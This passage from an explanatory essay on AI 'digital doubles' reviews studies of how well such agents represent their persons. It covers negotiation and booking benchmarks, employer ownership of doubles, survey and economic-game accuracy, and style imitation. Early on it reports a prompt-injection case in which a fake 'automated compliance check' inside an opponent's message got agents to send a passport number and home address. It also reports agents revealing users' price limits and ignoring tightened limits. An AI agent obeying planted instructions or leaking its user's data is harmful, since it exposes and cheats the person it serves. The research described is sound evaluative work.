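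Liu measured the harm from such remarks by scoring how far a deal moves from the user's limit towards the best terms a faithful agent could get. If Keane's limit is €145 and the best possible deal is €185, a deal at €165 scores (165 − 145)/(185 − 145) = 0.5. The careful rule-following agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence giving away the limit, its average fell to 0.00. Forcing the same disclosure on two of the language models lowered their scores by about 0.3 in cases where they reached a deal both with and without it and hadn't already revealed the limit themselves.

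These are worst-case figures, because Liu programmed the opponent to exploit any limit it learned. A human opponent would probably do the same, but current language models often fail to when they bargain.

The most damaging tactic was hiding an instruction in a message. In one case, the other side's message included a fake "automated compliance check" requiring AI agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent sent both. Across the 17 models, agents obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that included one. False urgency and invented legal limits had no clear effect.

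Some agents also failed to follow their users' updated instructions. In 30% of situations the user tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after that met the old limit but not the new one. An opponent could benefit from this just by waiting for Keane to change her mind.

### The double that stays when the employee leaves

An employer may supply the records, host the double and write its instructions. The BBC reports that Bloor Research, an analyst firm, now gives a double to everyone who joins. The firm used one marketing employee's double during her maternity leave instead of hiring a temporary replacement, and an analyst's double took over some of his work so he could retire gradually.

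Other doubles stay in use after their person has left the company. ECNS's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026) describes the double of a man who resigned from a gaming media company in Shandong, China. He consented to the double, which answers routine questions from staff, prepares presentations and sends calendar invitations, though a source at the company said it was not as smart as he was. A free tool called colleague.skill can build something similar from chat logs and weekly reports. A company that already holds these files could make a double of a former employee without that person's help.

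If Keane left her firm, the firm could keep her double and change its instructions so that it recommended a particular steel supplier. Clients who had trusted her for years might follow the advice because it sounded like hers. The firm could also leave the double unchanged, in which case it would go on defending a design method she had since given up. Keane probably wouldn't see either happen, because firms normally close the accounts of people who leave.

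In *Arriving now the digital twin* (2025), Josh Bersin, who writes about human resources, suggests that a company owns the work and inventions its people produce there, though he says he is no lawyer. He sees keeping that knowledge as a major use for doubles. But in HCAMag's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, Skellett of Bloor Research thinks the double belongs to the individual, and asks why an employer who has been renting the person can't rent the digital version after the person leaves.

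Lawyers haven't settled who owns an employee's double. Mondaq's *AI digital twins in the workplace* says employment law has traditionally let employers own intellectual property created at work, unless a contract says otherwise, but a double also copies an employee's judgement and way of communicating. In Mondaq's *Who Owns Your Digital Twin?*, the law firm Gowling WLG asks whether a former employee could object that the company was exploiting their professional persona. It advises employers to cover ownership and later use in contracts before a dispute arises. Dagens PS's *Skapa en AI-klon*, a Swedish report, expects future disputes to shape the rules.

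If the double belongs to Keane, she leaves the firm with a model built from her clients' confidential drawings and her colleagues' emails. If it belongs to the firm, it can give bad advice in her manner after she has gone. They could divide it, with the firm keeping the project files and Keane keeping whatever makes the double sound and decide like her, but fine-tuning mixes these together in the same weights. Giving Keane a copy wouldn't help much, because the firm would still have its own.

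Liability gives the employer another reason to control the double. Anjali Malik, an employment lawyer, told HCAMag that the employer will usually be responsible for mistakes made by a double used in its business. The employer will therefore reasonably want to decide what the double may say, even where Keane would say something else.

### Records, models and duties

The natural reply is that this gives Keane a reason to control her own double rather than do without one. She could keep the records herself, choose the model, and impose duties of loyalty on the double or the companies behind it.

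If she held the records herself, her employer couldn't edit them and she could take them to a new supplier. None of these experiments tests whether doubles behave differently when their people hold the records. But the agents in both of Liu's benchmarks had correct information about what their users wanted, and many still disclosed the private parts of it. Holding the records would do little to stop a double from disclosing them when it fills in a form.

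The choice of model made a large difference in the experiments. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, succeeded in 82% of Liu's booking tasks and 71% of the negotiations, while Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, succeeded in 12% and 6%. The more successful models also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so Keane wouldn't have to accept more interruptions to get a more faithful double. If she ran an open-weight model on her own computer, its supplier couldn't retrain or replace it without her agreement. But she would have to rely on published tests to choose one, since people in *Project Deal* often couldn't tell a stronger agent from a weaker one by its results. Liu didn't test the closed models that many people would use for a double.

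Telling an agent to be loyal helps only a little. When Liu added a checklist of the rules to the booking instructions, success rose by nine percentage points for one model and five for another. In the negotiations, a checklist of the agent's legal duties made no clear difference to the one model Liu tried it on.

Software that restricts what an agent can see or do works better against particular failures. A filter that hid optional form fields, reviews and advertising from the booking agents cut the sharing of unneeded details from 8.8% of tasks to 0.3% for one model, and from 9.9% to 2.9% for the other. It did nothing about details that the user wanted to approve. In the negotiations, a program that checked binding steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the agent could still reveal the user's limit in its messages, which the program didn't read.

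Keane could approve every important step herself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes settings that let Claude read a calendar freely but make it ask before it sends an invitation. It also notes that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests, and suggests approving a whole plan in advance instead. Liu's simulated users answered every question correctly and never got tired, so the benchmarks probably overstate how reliable approval would be for Keane at the end of a long day.

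A legal duty of loyalty would be a different kind of protection. It would have to fall on the company that supplies or hosts the double, because Keane can't sue her double the way a client can sue a human agent who cheats them. Liu cites several legal scholars who want AI agents designed to meet such duties. His benchmarks can detect some breaches, but they can't show whether a law would make companies prevent them.

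Such a law would also have to cover harm that arises when different companies' agents deal with each other. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If another platform's agent tricked Keane's double into revealing her lowest price, and the double then sold her car too cheaply, each company could blame the other's agent, and she might have nobody with authority over both companies to complain to.

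## How closely present doubles match their persons' decisions

A double could also sell Keane's car too cheaply because it misjudged what she would accept, even if nobody tricked it. Researchers have mostly used surveys to measure how often doubles misjudge their persons, because the person and the double can answer the same question from the same list of options. Nearly all the published figures therefore describe survey answers. Only a few experiments have looked at choices with money at stake, and the sums were small.

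### Two encouraging results

One of the first large tests used doubles that Park and colleagues built from interviews. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that these doubles reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Doubles built from interviews alone picked the person's exact answer 69.4% of the time, which is 87% of the people's own consistency. The ratio rose to 92% when the doubles also had the person's answers to other survey questions.

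Much shorter interviews might have done nearly as well. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Doubles given only demographic details, such as age, race and political party, scored 60.4%.

The other encouraging result comes from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for which 2,058 Americans each spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Researchers hold back 88 questions, give a model the rest of a person's answers and ask it to predict the missing ones. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, the first doubles built this way reached 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. The doubles reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers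 tested.

Ratios near 90% are less impressive than they sound. On Park and colleagues' questions, a program that always picked the most common answer, with no information about any individual, would be right 59.3% of the time. That is 75% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again.

### Four ways to score a double

Park and colleagues' accuracy figure counts only exact matches, while the Twin-2K-500 figure also gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, where two answers can differ by at most 6, a double that answers 6 when its person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

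Suppose Keane, her sister and a colleague use this scale to rate how much they agree that honesty pays in business, that flying is enjoyable and that they would move abroad for work. Their average answers are 6, 4 and 2. One builder makes doubles that give the average answer to every question. Another makes doubles that put the three people in the right order on every question but miss each answer by one point. The people themselves would score 0.95 if they answered again.

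| | Real answers | Average doubles | Ranking doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keane | 7, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 2, 2 |
| Her sister | 6, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 2 | 5, 3, 4 |
| Her colleague | 5, 5, 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Accuracy | | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Relative accuracy (accuracy ÷ 0.95) | | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Correlation across questions, averaged over people | | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Correlation across people, averaged over questions | | 0 | 1 |

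The average doubles score best on three of the four measures, although they contain no information about Keane or anyone else. They do well on correlation across questions because all three people agree more strongly about honesty than about moving abroad, which anyone could have guessed. Correlation across people measures, for each question, whether the people who gave higher answers have doubles that also gave higher answers. The average doubles all give the same answers, so they score 0 on this measure.

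A high correlation across people isn't enough for a personal double either. When the Rotterdam firm writes, Keane needs her double to refuse, rather than accept a little less eagerly than her colleagues' doubles would.

### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports a harder test of the Twin-2K-500 doubles. The researchers designed 19 studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, hiring by algorithm and the sharing of misinformation. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone would be to share a particular article. They then invited the people behind the doubles to answer the new questions, and 1,784 did.

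GPT-4.1 acted as each person's double and answered the same questions, with that person's full record of about 128,000 characters in its instructions. For comparison, the researchers also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person and with no information about them, and generated random answers without a model.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
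|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Doubles given more than 500 answers about a person were 0.002 more accurate than doubles given 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. Without any personal information, GPT-4.1 was 0.105 more accurate than random guessing, and the full record added another 0.014, so nearly nine-tenths of the doubles' advantage over guessing came from the base model. An accuracy of 0.748 means that on a seven-point scale the double's answer is about a point and a half from the person's.

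The full record did more to help the doubles tell people apart, raising the correlation across people from 0.145 to 0.197, which is still weak. On a typical question, the doubles' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197 squared). Park and colleagues originally reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated it across questions rather than across people.

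Correlation and accuracy can also move separately in real data. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The doubles became much better at telling who felt less in control than others, but only slightly better at giving each person's answer.

The correlations were somewhat higher for questions about personality, conflict and people's dealings with technology. They were lower for politics and for questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others. Whether Keane would put her father in a care home is one of those questions, so her double might give the answer that sounds kinder.

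### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors, and found five. They had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

The doubles' answers varied less than the people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average double was also closer to the same model given no information about anyone than to the person it was meant to copy. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap, it was 0.175 from the model and 0.252 from the person.

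People's own inconsistency explains some of the larger gap, but not all of it. When people in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by about 0.18. If that held for the new questions too, even a double that matched people as well as their own repeat answers did would miss by about 0.18. The doubles missed by considerably more.

The doubles also relied on stereotypes. Those with a full record were only 0.132 from the doubles given only demographics, closer than they were to either the bare model or the person. A double of Keane with this fault would answer largely as the model predicts an Irish engineer in her forties would, even if her own answers to 500 other questions suggested different answers.

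Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. Some of this difference may reflect how consistently each group answers surveys. In Park and colleagues' new test, doubles given both interviews and survey answers had accuracy gaps of 2.7 percentage points by education and 2.6 by income. The gaps in people's own consistency were larger, at 3.5 and 3.9 points.

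The doubles were more likely than their persons to think that people can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. When rating ideas for creativity, they marked ideas down for having come from humans. DAPLab, a Columbia laboratory that worked on the dataset, also reports that answers become more progressive as descriptions of people get longer. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in their doubles, so such leanings may depend on the model or the material.

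Finally, the doubles were too rational. When a question had a correct answer, they tended to give it whether or not the person knew it. They also didn't show the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often once a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it. A double that never overlooks a surcharge might be a better shopper than Keane, but it wouldn't predict what she buys. Peng and colleagues suggest that doubles may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies.

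People tend to keep whatever option is preselected for them, and the doubles showed this habit strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The base model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. Tests built from famous studies can therefore make doubles look more human than they are.

People may find it hard to guess where doubles go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict average results for people and for doubles in five of the experiments. The real effect on people fell within the range of the experts' predictions in all five, but the effect on doubles fell outside the predicted range in three.

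### What the doubles miss about a person

Twin-2K-500 produced both an encouraging result and a discouraging one, with the same people and much the same doubles. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain this by dividing each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular response to this question + noise

Suppose people's average agreement with "I would move abroad for work" is 4 out of 7. Keane tends to answer every question half a point below average. She is another two points lower on this question because of her father, and today she happens to answer half a point higher than usual. Her answer is 4 − 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.

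The people in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could split the variation around the average answers into three parts. They estimated that 38.8% was noise, 6.4% came from people's general tendencies and 54.8% came from their particular responses to particular questions. The doubles recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the particular responses. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the particular responses.

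More than half of what made these people differ from the average was still there a month later, and the doubles missed most of it. This counts against explaining the doubles' errors in general by people's inconsistency. But people's answers were also inconsistent enough to give some support to sceptics about fixed preferences. People may be more or less consistent in decisions about their own lives than in answering these survey questions.

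Ahn and colleagues also compared the doubles with a rule that predicts each person's answer by averaging the other participants' answers. The rule was more accurate in all four datasets they tested, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. On Twin-2K-500, by their reconstruction, its accuracy was 92.6% of the people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the doubles. The 88% figure is therefore lower than a builder could get without using any information about the individual.

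This comparison shows that a high accuracy score is no evidence that a double knows its person. The comparison is arguably unfair as a test of usefulness, because the rule needs other people's real answers to a question, while a double can attempt a question that nobody has answered before.

The doubles captured some real differences between individuals. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation around the averages the predictions explained, and in the Columbia study the best version explained 4.44%. When they matched each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the figure never rose above 0.04% in 10,000 attempts.

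The doubles recovered much more of that personal information on some questions than on others. In Twin-2K-500, what they recovered made up 13.4% of the variation in responses about which policies people supported, but only 0.4% on other questions, even though there was about as much to recover in both groups. A likely reason is that knowing someone's party and ideology from their record helps a lot in predicting their views on taxes but little in predicting most other things.

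The records may lack the necessary information, or the model may fail to use it. There is some evidence for both. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the same records, together with other participants' answers to the target question. It explained 15.35% of the variation in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28% for the language model, so the records contained more information than the doubles used. But when Peng and colleagues tried a similar method on their new questions, its correlation across people stayed below 0.29, even after training on 650 people's answers. Perhaps answers to 500 general questions don't reveal much about how a person will answer a new one.

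Some researchers are trying to help models make better use of the records. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts a person's answers into three profiles, covering background, ways of deciding, and preferences. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a program that learns which past answers should influence each kind of prediction, and in which direction. Both approaches could help with information already in the record, but neither could recover Keane's reason for staying in Cork if none of her answers touched on it.

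Other recent studies have also found that common answers and population averages explain much of the doubles' apparent success. The best version of Kinzinger and Hartmann's doubles, built from the German household survey, reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.590. But Ahn and colleagues note that a model with no information about the person also got many of those questions right, because each had one popular answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports one test in which models received each person's measured personality profile and others in which personality was inferred from writing. Clear signs of individual prediction appeared only for some combinations of model and trait, most convincingly with GPT-4.

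### Newer models and further training

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Comparisons so far give only limited support to the idea that better models make better doubles. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off.

Fine-tuning made the Columbia doubles disagree with one another about as much as people do, but less often in the way their own persons would. The spread of their answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. When Ahn and colleagues checked individuals, however, the person-specific responses that the doubles recovered accounted for only 1.7% of the variation, down from 4.3% before fine-tuning. For the Twin-2K-500 doubles, which were also fine-tuned, the figure fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

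Fine-tuning seems to help most when the training data include the question the double will have to answer. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science studies. Its predictions explained 7.57% of the variation around the average answers in those studies, but only 0.73% in 40 studies it had not seen, where an ordinary model's predictions explained 1.77%. Park and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned an open-weight model on other people's interviews and their answers to the same questions it had to answer. That model reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey, their best result. A builder could train Keane's double on other engineers' answers to job offers, if anybody had collected them, but would find few examples for most of the decisions she faces.

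Li, Wei and Wang (2025) report a more optimistic finding in *Predicting Behaviors with Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Digital Twins of Consumers*. A model fine-tuned on readily available consumer data, with context supplied by retrieval, can reportedly simulate consumers' choices and evaluations accurately. This is plausible for shopping, where a person's record can hold many choices of the same kind the double must predict.

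The best reply to the Columbia study is a new test by Park and colleagues, who repeated several of the study's checks with Claude Opus 5.5. They found the same problem in doubles that had only demographics, which agreed with a version of the model that had no personal information 75% of the time and with their own persons only 61%. Doubles that had interviews and survey answers agreed more often with their persons (73%) than with the impersonal version (64%).

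The richer records also reduced most of the distortions across the whole sample:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in a question's mean answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
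| Typical size of effects in experiments, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The doubles' political opinions fit together more neatly than real people's do, and the doubles overreacted in experiments, but they were clearly more than stereotypes.

The newer model may explain some of the difference from the Columbia results, but the questions probably explain a good deal of it. Columbia's questions were new and covered 19 unrelated subjects. Park and colleagues' doubles filled in missing answers to a survey using the rest of that survey, a long interview about the person's life, or both. The team checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for overlap and removed 27 survey questions as near-duplicates. In their interviews, people still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example,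 a double can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

It is fine for a double to use such clues, and Keane would want hers to. But this makes Park and colleagues' figures a guide to how well a double would match her on decisions that her records discuss, while Columbia's are closer to what she could expect on new ones. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on Columbia's questions, which are public, would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

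Park and colleagues have not released the interview transcripts, to protect privacy, so outsiders can't easily check how much the interviews revealed. Three of the team also founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected its data before the company existed. Several of their published results show doubles performing poorly, and the worst concern money.

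### Choices with money at stake

Participants in Park and colleagues' study played five economic games in which they could earn real money. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Other games tested whether players would trust a partner, repay a partner's trust, or contribute to a common fund. The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from what the person did.

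When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for doubles given only demographics and 0.29 for doubles given interviews and survey answers. The two-hour interviews about people's lives therefore did not help predict how generous or trusting they would be with money. The doubles with more information were also slightly worse at telling people apart. Their choices had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 with people's own, compared with 0.56 for doubles given only demographics and 0.90 for people's second attempt.

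One cause was the excessive rationality that Peng and colleagues had described. The doubles leaned towards the choice that earned the most money, and richer records didn't reduce this. Fine-tuned models came closer, missing by about 0.24 on average, but they did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. They also contributed too much, whereas the doubles without fine-tuning had contributed too little.

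Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is involved. Someone can sincerely describe herself as generous and still keep most of the money when she could share it. If so, a longer interview won't help much, and a double needs records of what the person did in similar situations.

Other experiments give this some support. In Ellis and Huang's lottery study, where choices could also affect what people earned, past choices did improve an agent's predictions, and those choices were exactly the right kind of record. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) built agents from human play in a few "seed" games and used them to predict how people would first play a random sample of 1,500 related games. The agents' predictions were more accurate than those of both standard game theory and ordinary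 language models. But the agents predicted how groups of people play, not how individuals do, so the result shows only that a little data on relevant behaviour can correct a model's unrealistic predictions about people in general.

These findings are fairly encouraging for a double that reorders Keane's groceries, because her shopping history is full of similar purchases. They are less encouraging for a rare decision such as the Rotterdam offer, because her records hold only two like it. The games were also much easier to predict than her decision in one respect, since the players could lose only a small payment. None of these experiments compared a double's choice with its person's on a decision as large as moving abroad.

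### How many people doubles can replace

Doubles that are too inaccurate for Keane may still let researchers who study groups do fewer interviews, because the researchers can correct the doubles' errors with some real people's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* argues that the usual accuracy tests don't show how many interviews this would save.

A standard result in statistics gives a rough answer. If *r* is the correlation across people between doubles and persons, and the researcher has accurate doubles' averages for the whole population, the number of people needed falls from *n* to about

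*n*(1 − *r*²)

At the Columbia study's correlation of 0.197, using doubles would cut the number of people a survey needs from 1,000 to about 961. Halving the number would require a correlation of about 0.71. Ahn and colleagues report a median correlation of only 0.028 in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which would save less than one person in 1,000.

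## Whether writing like the person shows deciding like the person

A double that only ticks boxes in a survey writes nothing that could sound like its person. The people who deal with Keane's double will mostly read its emails. If the emails sound like her, readers will probably assume that the decisions in them are hers too, which was reasonable when only she could write that way.

Style is easier to copy than decisions because nearly everything a person writes displays it. If Keane left out the greeting in 4,900 of 5,000 emails, a model can learn that she does so 98% of the time, give or take less than half a percentage point, whatever the emails were about. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) used software to measure the distance between the styles of Amazon reviews, taking two of about 700 words by each of 2,144 people, always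 about different kinds of product. Two reviews by one person were closer in style than two by different people about 96% of the time, which suggests that such habits are stable. Important decisions are much rarer, and people often don't write down their reasons.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) ran an early test of a written double in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers to each question from the model, without picking out the best, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

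The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from among the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. An expert who recognised Dennett's answer 39% of the time and otherwise guessed would also score 51%. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's.

This was partly a test of views, because a philosopher's opinions help make an answer recognisable. But an expert could reject an answer for getting Dennett's position wrong or choose one for sounding like him, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. The model sometimes wrote things in his style that he would not have endorsed. Dennett had also published his views at length, so the training data covered many of them. Testing whether the model could think as he did would require questions he had never written about, and he would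 have to say whether he agreed with each answer.

The format helped the model because it had four attempts at each question, and an expert went wrong if any of them was more convincing than the real answer. But it also made fooling people harder than it would be in ordinary life, because the experts knew that four of the five answers were fake and could compare them side by side. Keane's clients would see a single email and have no particular reason to doubt it.

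### Imitating ordinary writers

Few people leave as much writing as Dennett. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on about 400 everyday writers of emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts. Each model got five samples of a writer's work and a summary of another text by the same writer, and had to write that text in the writer's style. The researchers then used software to judge whether the result matched the writer and whether it looked machine-made. The models came fairly close in news and email. In blogs and forums they tended to use a generic tone, and more samples helped only a little.

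Wang and colleagues gave each model a summary of what the author had said, including any decision, to measure style separately from content. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown whether a model could decide as the author did. If the text had been Keane's reply to Rotterdam, the summary would already have included her decision to turn the job down.

Gupta and Ishihara used newer models and left more of the content to them. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style, gave each model three reviews by one of them, and asked it to review a different kind of product. A new review passed if its style was close enough to the examples for the software to attribute it to the same author. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Adding detailed style advice to the prompt made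 little difference for most models.

Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the examples. With a prompt that firmly prohibited copying, they still contained 690. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 identical sentences when they compared different reviews by the same people.

Some of the copied sentences were verdicts on a product. One of them, "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", appeared in a review of a different product. Three reviews of other products can't show whether the reviewer would have been happy with this one. The model that sounded most like the reviewers also most often copied their old sentences into reviews of different products. If Keane's double did the same, it might tell a client that a beam was "fine as drawn" because she had once written that about a different beam.

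### Training on an author's complete works

In both of those studies the models worked from prompts alone. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that fine-tuning can produce a far more convincing voice. Writers from leading American graduate programmes and three AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the closer imitation.

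When the models worked from prompts, readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human imitations. The published odds imply that they chose the AI passage about 29% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the same group of readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time, and general readers chose it 80% of the time. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal among expert readers. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers moved towards valuing the process and intention behind a text more than its quality.

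The AI was compared with other imitators, not with Atwood or Rushdie, so the result doesn't show that readers would mistake its work for theirs. All the writers, human and AI, also had detailed instructions about what each passage should contain. The fine-tuned models had learned how an author would tell a given story, but that doesn't show they could predict which story the author would choose to tell.

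Imitating an author's voice convincingly was also cheap. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found no sign that authors with more published work were easier to imitate. Keane's employer could probably afford this for every engineer, but her emails are shorter and messier than a novelist's collected works, so the imitation might be less convincing.

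The same training may help much less with decisions. Guo and colleagues found that it helped more with chat than with opinions, and Ye and colleagues found that doubles were no better at prediction when they talked more like their owners.

### Reading personality from posts

Writing might still reveal personality as well as style. If a double could tell from Keane's emails how anxious or outgoing she is, it would have some basis for predicting choices she had never written about. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, the personality study mentioned earlier, tested this with 125 Facebook users, whose posts averaged 867 words per user. Four models each read a user's posts and answered a 60-question personality test as that user. The answers gave a score from 1 to 5 for each of five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

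On such a scale, it is easy to calculate how much a model gains just by staying near the middle. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.7, which is typical for these traits. Guessing the population mean for everyone gives an average error of

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.56

while giving each person a score drawn at random from the population gives

2σ/√π ≈ 0.79

The random guesses do worse because the guesses vary as well as the people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* mainly compared models with such guesses, so a model could beat them just by keeping its answers near the middle. The study therefore also compared the models with the population mean and with their own answers when they had no posts to read.

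Those checks removed much of the apparent success. For openness, Gemma, a small model from Google, had an average error of 0.49 when it read the posts and 0.47 when it didn't, compared with 0.68 for random draws. GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them, but it varied widely between people. It was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users scored high on openness, so answers that leaned high were usually close, but they were far off for people who disliked novelty.

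The posts helped most where a model's default answers were poor. They cut Llama 3.1's average error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, but that was only slightly better than random draws from the population, which had an error of 0.75. GPT-4 gave the clearest evidence of using the posts to tell people apart, mainly on agreeableness, though not consistently across traits.

The models also had trouble using personality information once they had it. When they received a user's true personality scores instead of the posts, only GPT-4 gave answers that convincingly matched the scores, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. A double could therefore correctly identify Keane as reserved and still answer as a sociable person would.

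Giving the models more text did not steadily improve their accuracy. The study took six users with especially long texts and gave the models each user's writing a piece at a time. GPT-4's errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and often stayed about the same. Its advantage over the smaller models was more stable answers. Gemma stopped giving valid answers once the text passed roughly 3,500 words. All four models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of long records. Facebook posts are also written for an audience, so Keane's private messages might reveal more.

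### Advisers who share a person's reasons

A double can sound like its person by giving the reasons she would give, as well as by using her turns of phrase. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI adviser's reasons and decisions don't match. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three advisers.

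One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go | Being there shows that you care about her |
| Shares only the decision | Go | It will strengthen your reputation |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay at home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself |

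Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision: 40% of the time they picked the one that shared only their reasons, 31% the one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and 29% the one that shared only their decision. The researchers suggest that people may want an adviser to offer an alternative, as long as it starts from what they care about.

A less interesting explanation is that the adviser that supposedly disagreed with a participant may sometimes have given her the answer she wanted, along with reasons she liked. The researchers inferred what participants would do in each dilemma from the questionnaire instead of asking them, and they acknowledge that a person's measured values may not match her decision. For example, someone who cares more about friendship than achievement might still want to stay at home that evening.

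Either way, the result is awkward for anyone who judges a double by its reasons. Keane's version of the third adviser would tell her to accept the Rotterdam job because the money would pay for her father's care. As advice this could be useful, since she could answer that strangers in the house terrify him. In an email already sent to Rotterdam, it would be a mistake that is hard to notice, because an acceptance that gave their father as the reason would sound exactly like Keane to her sister, who might question one that mentioned only the salary.

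Participants next considered new situations, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would do in them. The preference for shared reasons disappeared, and none of the advisers was a clear favourite. Participants were more likely to reject all the advisers when the adviser's role went beyond giving advice. They chose none in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about letting one draft a message and 38% about letting one act. The questions about consulting and acting used the same six situations, so the 12% and 38% can be fairly compared. People with more lopsided values were also more likely to refuse help with a draft, at 41% for the most lopsided third and 16% for the least.

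These were hypothetical choices about advisers built from questionnaire scores, and none of the advisers imitated anyone's voice. Two experiments described earlier came closer to having people judge their own agents, which acted on their choices or instructions. Participants in Ellis and Huang's lottery study couldn't reliably pick the more accurate agent, and those in *Project Deal* often didn't notice a weaker one. Knowing your own preferences therefore doesn't seem to be enough to spot the better agent.

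### What a familiar voice tells the reader

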